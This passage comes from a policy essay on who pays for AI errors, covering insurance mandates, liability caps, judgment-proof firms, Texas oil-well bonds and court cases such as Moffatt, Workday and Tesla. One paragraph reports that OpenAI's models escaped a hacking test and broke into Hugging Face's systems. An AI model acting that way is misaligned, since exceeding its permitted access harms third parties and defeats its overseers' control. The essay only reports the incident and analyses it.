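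This is why Trout opposes a broad insurance mandate covering many developers, deployers and kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for these clients by keeping prices low, and would wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest companies would meet the requirement through captives (insurers they own), and these would do little to restrain them.

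Trout's preferred insurance mandate would apply only to the leading developers and to named catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. It would require a financially strong insurer and forbid captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Weil, by contrast, would let a developer with enough capital insure itself.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Much above $500 million, Trout thinks the market would probably fail, and developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power.

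A mutual insurer returns its surplus to its members, so they gain from preventing losses. They understand the technology, can lend the mutual their engineers, and have reason to watch each other, because one member's disaster costs them all. If the mutual is the only insurer, it also keeps the benefit of its safety research. In a competitive market, an insurer could spend money making a client safer and then lose that client to a rival offering a lower premium.

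Such a mutual would be better at supervising its members than at spreading their losses. Suppose it had five members and each paid $200 million a year, which is 10% of a $2 billion limit. One full claim would use up two years of premiums from all five, so the mutual would need substantial capital or reinsurance from the start.

Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to measure how safe a particular developer is, but even crude premiums can limit how much a company does if they rise with the scale of its operations. For example, a premium charged on each delegated invoice could have restrained the $30 million company even if the insurer knew nothing about the company's internal checks.

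Trout and Weil agree that strict liability would help. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge conduct by what is normal in an industry, so a single insurer would have a reason to keep the industry's standards low. Trout would tolerate a high enough cap on liability because it would lower premiums, but Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear even the most extreme losses. Neither the mandate nor the mutual that Trout proposes would cover the manufacturer, whose $50 million failure is half the size of what Trout calls a catastrophe.

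### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell's 1984 article on liability and regulation is the classic statement of the case for setting rules in advance. Not all of its four conditions favour rules, and applying them to a payment error leads to a different result than applying them to a catastrophe.

Liability works better than rules set in advance if the people who take a risk know more about it than the government does. The manufacturer knows more than the government about the benefit of delegating and the cost of checks. Weil makes the same argument about frontier developers, and adds that fixed rules give a company no reason to look for better safeguards than those the rules list.

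A firm knows more than a regulator about the benefit of delegating, but the regulator could know more about the rate of rare failures. A manufacturer that waits ten years, on average, for its first failure learns little from its own record, whereas a regulator that collected reports from 1,000 such firms would expect to hear of 100 failures a year.

Shavell's next condition is whether the injurer can pay for the harm in full. A large developer could pay a $50 million claim that might bankrupt a small firm, but no company could pay for Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe. Safety rules set in advance are better here because they apply to a company whatever its assets.

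The party that causes harm may also never be sued. A wrongly rejected job applicant, for example, is much less likely to sue than someone whose payment went missing. The argument for setting safety rules in advance is stronger where lawsuits are less likely.

Liability is often cheaper to administer than safety rules, because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must visit careful firms as well as careless ones. If 1,000 firms produce 100 serious failures a year, courts have at most 100 incidents to consider, while inspectors have 1,000 firms to visit. AI lawsuits may still be expensive, because both sides need experts to explain why a model failed, and the punitive damages Weil proposes would add a dispute about a catastrophe that never happened.

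By these criteria, liability seems suited to ordinary payment errors and rules to catastrophic failures. This fits Shavell's general conclusion that liability should mainly control the typical accidents that end in lawsuits, while governments should directly constrain major hazards to health and the environment. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither approach is always better and that using both generally does more good. Regulators get rules wrong because they lack perfect information, and liability gives injurers too little incentive to take care because they may avoid a suit or be unable to pay.

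### Reporting duties and SB 53

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue against relying on stricter liability for many AI risks. They say that in practice it would leave insurers to decide which safeguards companies need, and insurers lack the information to do this well. Companies can legally leave many AI incidents unreported. Few insurers employ people who can inspect a complex AI system, and there is little agreement on which safeguards work.

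Their argument covers the mundane errors in the invoice example. They list agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money incorrectly among the risks that insurers will find hard to model. They expect insurers to do better with self-driving car crashes, which are public and may be frequent enough to provide good data.

They also warn that an insurer may protect its client from lawsuits without making anyone safer. It might bring in lawyers straight after an incident to keep the details out of court, which would prevent other firms from learning from the incident. Their main evidence is the record of cyber insurance.

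Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should begin by requiring reports of risks and incidents. They admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards, so their evidence supports compulsory reporting better than it supports detailed rules on how to build or use AI. Good reports would also help liability insurers set prices, so this position is more compatible with Weil's than it first appears.

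They praise California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, as a step in this direction. It requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that put more weight on liability. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million for a major incident, one that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A penalty this small does little to make developers bear the cost of their errors, so the law has to work mainly through the information it produces. That information comes from large AI companies, so regulators would learn little from it about how often a manufacturer's agent pays the wrong supplier.

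### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of progress.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes proposed rules under which developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

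Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that ignores the risks can endanger everyone. His objection differs from Weil's. Even if most developers held back, the public's safety would depend on the least careful one, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would not help. Anthropic itself has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and safety, which suggests that some developers will hold back without a legal order but is not evidence that their competitors will.

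Anthropic's position has changed. In 2024, according to Weil, the company urged California's legislators to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before harm occurred. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now calls for a government able to block or deter dangerous deployments, though it also warns against heavy-handed powers.

Amodei's outline is not law, and one expert Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. Even if the outline became law, its tests would cover national security and loss of control, so a model could pass all of them and still make ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong part.

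### Where the three positions part

The optimists, the reformers of liability and insurance, and the advocates of advance rules give different answers to these factual questions:

- **Does the party that delegates pay for the harm?** The optimists think it often does. Weil and Trout think the law could make it pay for much more. If some losses are too large for any company or insurer, rules have to deal with them.
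- **Can a court find out which company caused a loss?** Weil's scheme depends on this even under strict liability.
- **Do people who expect to pay hold back?** If overconfidence or competition is stronger than the fear of paying, higher damages will not be enough without an insurer or a regulator to restrain them.
- **What can a firm learn about rare failures from its own record?** The optimists need firms to recognise an unreliable system before the expensive failure. Weil needs near misses to be likely before a catastrophe.
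- **Does staged rollout expose the important faults while few people depend on the system?** If it does, firms can correct many mistakes cheaply without a new law.
- **Can insurers tell a safe client from a dangerous one?** Weil and Trout need them to do so at least roughly. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they can for many kinds of AI.
- **Do regulators know which safeguards work?** If they don't, they can still require reports and tests, but detailed safety rules may cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

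## Whether the party that delegates pays for the harm

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that the party that delegates pays for the system's errors. This premise can fail in four main ways. The people a firm harms may never sue, a contract may pass the loss to another company, the loss may exceed everything the firm owns, or the firm may expect the government to rescue it.

### People who never sue

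Suing takes time and money, so people often accept small losses. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares, but many people would not have pursued a claim of that size.

Suppose an agent books appliance repairs. Each booking saves the firm $20, but one in ten goes wrong and costs the customer $300 in lost pay and spoiled food. The average harm is $30 per booking, so society would be better off if clerks did the work. If only one in five of these customers successfully claims compensation, the firm expects to pay $6 per booking and gains $14. It will keep using the agent even if it knows the failure rate exactly.

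Other victims know they have been harmed but cannot easily prove who caused it, or live in a different country from the company responsible. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the opacity of AI systems makes it persistently harder for claimants to get evidence, and that national borders add to the difficulty. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would be liable.

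Even a well-informed company may struggle to recover its costs from a developer with which it has no contract. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the dispute that followed. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither when CSIS published its account. This was a failed test, not an ordinary mistake in delegated work, but a bystander injured by a deployer's agent would be in a similar position, probably with less money for lawyers.

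### Contracts that pass the loss on

When a victim does claim, contracts help determine which company pays. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. If the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for its purchasing agent under such terms and the agent loses $50 million, the manufacturer can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. Developers also typically do not guarantee how well the system will perform.

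OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do promise to cover customers who are accused of infringing intellectual property. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also disclosed indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit. But the standard promise on intellectual property does not cover bodily injury, discrimination, fraud or harm caused by an agent acting on its own, which are the losses that matter most when a firm delegates decisions.

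These caps are largely consistent with premise 1 of the optimistic argument. The manufacturer decides how many invoices to delegate, and the cap leaves it with almost the whole loss. If the developer paid for every mistake, the manufacturer would have little reason to keep clerks on the riskier invoices.

The cap weakens the developer's incentive to make the agent more reliable. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers each pay $60,000 and delegate 100,000 invoices a year, and the agent fails once in five million invoices. Together they should expect 20 failures a year, costing $1 billion. The developer would owe them at most $1.2 million. A $10 million improvement that halved the failure rate would prevent $500 million of losses a year but save the developer only $600,000 in payments.

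Customers could correct this by paying more for the better agent, since it would save each of them an average of $500,000 a year. But they would need to know that it was better, and they would need some bargaining power. CSIS finds that even large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have few developers to choose from. In a December 2025 study of British law, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found that standard contracts shift liability from the large developers to smaller businesses.

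A cap of this kind binds only the companies that signed the contract, so a bystander can still sue the developer for the full harm if the law gives them a claim. Premise 1 is in greater danger when the contract leaves a large loss with a deployer that cannot pay it.

### Losses larger than the firm

Suppose the deployer is a small bookkeeping firm that pays invoices for its clients. It owns $5 million in assets but has access to far more of its clients' money. Delegating an invoice is still worth $20, and a rare failure still costs $50 million. The firm can lose only what it owns, so it considers only $5 million of that loss when deciding whether to delegate. Its clients and creditors bear the other $45 million.

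The firm's break-even failure rate is therefore $20 divided by $5 million, or one in 250,000. The break-even rate for society remains one in 2.5 million, so the firm will accept an agent that fails up to ten times as often as society's rate allows.

Such a firm will also take too few precautions. If its agent fails once in a million invoices, the $4 check that halves the failure rate would prevent $25 of harm per invoice on average but save the firm only $2.50. A spending limit that cut the worst loss from $50 million to $10 million would be worth nothing to the owners, who would lose $5 million either way.

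This calculation treats $5 million as everything the owners have to lose. If the business is profitable, they also stand to lose its future earnings, so a firm with little money in the bank may be more careful than its accounts suggest. Professional pride and the fear of losing a licence may also encourage care. There is some evidence from the oil industry on how much difference these make.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

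An oil producer that goes bankrupt can leave polluted water and unsealed wells for others to clean up. In June 2001, Texas passed a law to make this harder. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that producers had to buy private insurance, in the form of a bond, for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based the price on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

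Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure how the possibility of bankruptcy affects behaviour. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each producer did not have to comply until its annual licence came up for renewal. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already needed a bond with that of similar producers that did not yet need one, in the same month and at the same oil price.

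The changes were large. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these estimates:

| Outcome | All producers | Smallest 80% of producers |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among producers that left the industry | down 65% | down 76% |
| Violations of water protection rules | down 25% | down 33% |
| Oil and gas output | not estimated | down 5% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | down 69% | not estimated |

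An orphan well is one that its producer abandons without sealing, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas. Departing producers left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards.

The requirement also drove many small producers out of business. In the year it took effect, the share of producers leaving the industry rose by five to seven percentage points. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of producers, but only from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. The producers with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and most of the production moved to larger companies with better records.

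These differences by size are the strongest reason to think that bankruptcy protection had been encouraging risk. Large producers already had enough assets to pay for most of the damage they might cause, so the bond gave them little new reason to be careful. A change in oil prices or technology could also have reduced accidents across the industry, but it would not obviously have affected small producers so much and large ones so little. Boomhower also used producers in neighbouring Louisiana, which had not changed its rules, as a comparison group and found similar effects on departures and orphan wells.

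The estimate for blowouts is less certain because they are infrequent and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual producers. The estimated fall was 51% instead of 69% when measured against Louisiana. Blowouts are still the closest parallel to a rare AI failure, because producers do not choose to have them. The fall in orphan wells is a weaker parallel because abandoning a well is a decision, and the bond removed much of the reward for it.

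Like a small oil producer, a bookkeeping firm with a payment agent can cause a loss larger than it can pay for. The Texas results suggest that if such firms had to show they could pay, some would take more care and others would stop delegating. Some of the delegation that stopped might have been worthwhile. For example, if the agent fails once in five million invoices, the expected loss is $10, and delegation is worthwhile. But an insurer that knew little about AI might charge $25 for cover, and the firm would go back to using clerks.

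Bond requirements do not permanently guarantee that a company will pay for the harm it causes, because it can transfer a liability as well as insure it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that American companies often transfer low-revenue oil and gas wells to low-revenue companies, and that owners are less likely to seal a well after a transfer. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so the company that sells it may save a good deal. More than two decades after the bond requirement, the bill for orphan wells in Texas has reached a record $202 million and taxpayers are paying a growing share of it, according to Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (2026).

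Companies could do something similar with AI. A large manufacturer that would have to pay for any harm its agent caused might hire a small contractor to run the agent. If the contractor could not pay a claim, the victim would have to show that the manufacturer was also responsible. The manufacturer would still bear its own losses, so the arrangement would be most attractive where the likely victims were outsiders.

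### Whether AI developers can pay

The largest developers can pay for far more harm than a small oil producer can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. A $50 million claim would be less than 0.04% of that. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so much of the money has other uses, but the company could clearly pay for the failure in the invoice example many times over.

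Insurance would contribute little to a very large claim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle with authors who accused it of copying their books illegally. CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying the settlement from its balance sheet. Sellers reports only that insurance did not cover all of it, so insurers may have contributed. On either account, Anthropic bore a large loss itself and survived.

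The settlement shows that Anthropic could pay, but it is weaker evidence on whether developers pay for errors their systems make in delegated work. Anthropic had chosen how to obtain the books, and the victims could identify their own work and sue together. Someone who loses money because a customer's agent made one wrong decision has none of these advantages.

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus. In its own, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and even of the whole insurance industry (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warns that its current insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic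 AI-related incident'*).

The warning confirms that Anthropic does not expect insurance to cover losses beyond the company's own resources. It does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because companies have reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus when investors may sue over a risk that it left out.

Even a very rich developer is judgment-proof against a loss of that size. If Anthropic could use the whole $131 billion to compensate victims, it would still cover only 13% of the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example. Its break-even failure rate for such a risk would therefore be almost eight times what it would be if it paid for the whole loss. Weil proposes punitive damages to narrow this gap.

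### Expecting the government to pay

A company that expects a public rescue has even less reason to be careful. In an ordinary bankruptcy the owners lose what they invested, but a rescue may let them keep some of it. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the loss of caution that comes from expecting the government to pay.

Suppose a manufacturer could pay the whole $50 million but thinks there is a 40% chance the government would cover it. The manufacturer then expects to pay $30 million if the agent fails, and its break-even rate rises to one in 1.5 million.

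A government is unlikely to rescue a manufacturer because it lost a payment. A rescue is more plausible if a fault in one widely used model damages thousands of firms at once, or threatens a developer on which many of them depend. A firm that uses the same model as everyone else may therefore share in a rescue that a firm with an unusual agent probably wouldn't get. Expecting such help could encourage firms to choose the model whose failure would do the most widespread damage.

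The United States created public backstops for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, after private insurers would not cover the largest losses alone. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI catastrophes. It would pay only after losses across the industry had passed a set level.

A government guarantee need not make firms careless. Firms could pay for the protection in advance or repay the government afterwards, and those that take more risk could pay more. A free guarantee would legally shift part of the loss from firms to taxpayers. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support a private technology in this way when its public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines or renewable energy.

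There is little evidence so far that AI companies take more risks because they expect a government rescue. Anthropic warns investors that its insurance may not cover a large loss, which would be odd to emphasise if the company were confident that taxpayers would step in.

### The law in December 2026

European law is about to make developers responsible for more of the harm their systems cause. The Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A company cannot contract out of its liability to an injured person under the directive, so a cap of twelve months' fees would not protect a developer from a claim by a bystander injured by a defective system.

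The directive will not cover most of the losses in the invoice example. Only individuals can claim under it, and mainly for injury, damaged property or lost data. A manufacturer whose agent sent $50 million to the wrong account would have to rely on its contracts and on national law.

Some lawyers doubt that the directive will change much even for individuals. The 1985 directive it replaces produced few cases and fewer successful claims. Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the old rules largely ineffective.

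The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Proposed in September 2022, it would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove what had caused their harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that July. Victims who need to prove negligence must therefore use national law, with all the difficulties over evidence that Tran describes. British claimants face much the same problem, because British law mostly does not count AI as a product.

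In the United States, these claims depend mainly on state law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the claim, including what caused the harm.

Two Senate bills would shift the cost of harm in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, allow federal lawsuits against their developers, and restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers publish certain information about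 those systems.

The RISE Act's effect on delegation would depend on whether the professional can pay. If a lawyer lets an AI system draft contracts and must pay for its mistakes, the lawyer has reason to check the drafts, and the published information might help the lawyer judge which mistakes to expect. The developer would have less reason to prevent mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would give the developer more reason to prevent them, but deployers might delegate more freely if they could recover their losses more easily.

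In its 2026 survey, CSIS found that legislation to settle AI liability had stalled or been withdrawn in both the United States and Europe. In the meantime, contract terms and insurers' policy exclusions largely determine who pays. Stanciuc reported in October that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. This preference makes the lack of liability legislation more important, because lawsuits can restrain only companies that existing law allows victims to sue.

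### Which losses firms do bear

Optimists can reply that these problems are exceptions, because firms bear many AI losses themselves and the largest companies have a great deal to lose. This is convincing for mistakes that mainly hurt the firm that delegated. If the manufacturer's agent orders the wrong part or pays the same invoice twice, the manufacturer loses the money unless it can recover it, even if nobody sues. Contract law usually holds the manufacturer to what its agent agreed, and the cap on the developer's liability limits how much of the loss it can pass back.

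The reply also works fairly well when a large company harms customers who notice the mistake and can switch to another provider. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists legal liability, regulatory costs and damage to customers' trust among the consequences of a serious AI incident. A company with $131 billion on hand and a business to protect has good reason to avoid a failure that costs its customers $50 million, even if its contracts let it pay them very little.

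A company's wealth gives much less protection to people who do not know that an AI system harmed them, or for whom a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover. A rich company can afford to compensate the customers in the repair example, but it will pay only those who claim. Premise 1 is therefore likely to fail for such losses, however large the company is. It will also often fail where a small firm controls other people's money or safety, unless the law or the firm's clients require the firm to carry enough insurance.

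Many failures cause some losses that the firm bears and others that it does not. If the manufacturer's agent sends $50 million to the wrong account, the manufacturer may lose all of it. If a supplier then goes out of business because that money didn't arrive, its employees lose their jobs and probably have no claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer's break-even calculation includes the missing payment but not the employees' lost wages.

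## Whether responsibility can be traced when many parties share a decision

Even a rich firm pays for harm only if somebody can show it was responsible, which is hard when several companies and people contributed to the error. Suppose the manufacturer's AI purchasing agent orders a part that is too weak, and the machine breaks and injures a bystander. The model developer may say that the product maker wrote vague instructions. The product maker may blame the model, or the manufacturer for turning off approvals. The manufacturer may blame the employee who handles flagged orders and let this one through. All of these accounts could be partly true.

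### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it too easy to blame the leader, who may not have known what subordinates were doing, or to excuse individuals by blaming the whole organisation. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and knew.

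In the case of the weak part, responsibility is hard to trace because neither the developer nor the manufacturer has all the information it would need to see that delegating this order was a mistake. The developer may know how often its model misreads technical specifications, but it doesn't know that this specification concerns safety. The manufacturer knows that the part matters, but it doesn't know how often the model makes such errors.

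In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that could exist even if one person built, owned and operated the machine. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and roughly foresee what it will do. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn may lack that control, so nobody can fairly be blamed. One can object that somebody still chose to use an unpredictable machine. Strict liability can also make people pay without blaming them, so the gap matters most under negligence.

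The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish pointed out that people may also blame the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take over, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

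The manufacturer could create a crumple zone by giving one employee 600 flagged payments to review in an eight-hour day, or 48 seconds for each. The employee would be responsible on paper for decisions that nobody could properly check in that time. But an employer usually has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work, so blaming the employee would not protect the manufacturer from the bystander's claim. A crumple zone weakens incentives more when the nearest human is a customer or an independent contractor, because the company that designed the system may then avoid paying.

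### The chance of escaping a claim

Suppose a firm that causes harm has a chance s of having to pay for it, and pays D when it does. Its expected payment per failure is sD, so delegation is profitable for the firm whenever

p < B/(sD)

For the bookkeeping firm with $5 million in assets, bankruptcy protection alone raised the break-even failure rate from one in 2.5 million invoices to one in 250,000. If the firm also has to pay for only one failure in ten, its expected payment per failure drops to $500,000 and its break-even rate rises to one in 25,000. An agent that fails once in 50,000 invoices then looks profitable to the firm, with an expected cost of $10 per invoice against a gain of $20, but it costs society an average of $1,000 per invoice. A firm that delegated 100,000 invoices a year to this agent would expect to make $1 million a year while causing an average of $100 million of harm.

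Courts could correct for this with larger awards, as Weil proposes for catastrophic risks, but only if the firm could pay ten times the harm, here $500 million. The bookkeeping firm already loses everything the first time it pays, so a larger award would not change its choice.

Splitting liability can weaken incentives even when every responsible party pays. If a court divides a $50 million loss equally among three companies and each pays its share, the victim is fully compensated. But a manufacturer that expects this split counts only $16.7 million of the loss when deciding whether to delegate, so its break-even rate rises to about one in 833,000.

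One in ten is an assumption, and the true chance must vary widely with the type of harm. It is probably low in hiring. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation over them. Experts say this may be because many applicants do not know that an employer used AI, and because suing over new technology is complicated. Some of the tools may also have done no harm, so the small number of cases does not show how many people were harmed but did not sue.

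### How courts have divided the blame

The simplest case involves Air Canada's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the site had the correct rule, which did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

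In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), writing for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, interpreted Air Canada's defence as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so it had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

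In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline or a supplier had caused the chatbot's mistake, because no supplier was a party to the case. Moffatt had dealt with only one company and had kept a screenshot. The decision is encouraging for optimists about liability because the company that deployed the chatbot had to pay and could not blame the software. But a tribunal decision on an $880 claim does not bind other courts, and most victims of such errors do not have a screenshot.

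The lawsuit against Workday is much harder to resolve. Employers use Workday's software to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley claims to have applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and received no offers. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His lawsuit alleged that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that the discrimination laws did not cover it.

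In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed. Federal law covers an employer's "agent", meaning someone who acts on its behalf, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting candidates. The court treated rejection by a program the same as rejection by a person.

Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically black colleges. The employers using the tool do not know this, so they would not be guilty of intentional discrimination. If the law did not reach the vendor either, the court wrote, it appeared that "no party would be liable" for it. This gap arises because several parties share the decision, and the court's reading of "agent" closes it without excusing the employers.

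The ruling only allowed Mobley to try to prove these allegations. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026, the judge let them argue that the tools had an unequal effect on older applicants, a claim that does not require proof of intent (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters.

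More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November, the company asked the court to break up the group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Workday says it "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer chose whether to turn them on and how to configure them, so Workday wants the court to examine its role job by job. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

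Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The applicants who gave statements described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues from this that its tools did not cause the rejections. The similar outcomes also illustrate why applicants rarely sue, since they cannot tell from a rejection whether software played a part. If the judge breaks up the group, each applicant will have to decide whether one lost job is worth a lawsuit, and Workday's chance of having to pay will probably fall sharply.

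*Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

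In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums cover only Tesla's third of about $129 million in total harm, but the punitive award raises Tesla's total payment to almost twice that harm. If Tesla had to pay that much after about half of such crashes, its expected payment would roughly match the harm.

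Tesla probably did not expect this verdict when it designed Autopilot. The company turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury awarded (Electrek, 2026). A large verdict may still change how Tesla designs later systems, and Electrek reports that dozens of similar cases are moving through the courts.

McGee does not fit Elish's description well. He made a serious mistake by looking away from the road at 62 mph, and the jury put most of the blame on him. But it also held Tesla partly responsible. The jury had heard about public claims about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, which could have encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla later argued that this evidence was unfair.

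In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the driver was primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court applied it to Tesla's share of compensatory damages.

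These cases also took a long time. Moffatt waited about 15 months for a decision on a simple claim. The Tesla crash happened more than seven years ago, and the company may not have to pay for some time. At an interest rate of 8%, a dollar due in eight years costs a company 54 cents today, unless the court adds interest. The managers who approved a risky design may also have left before the company has to pay.

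### What driver assistance suggests

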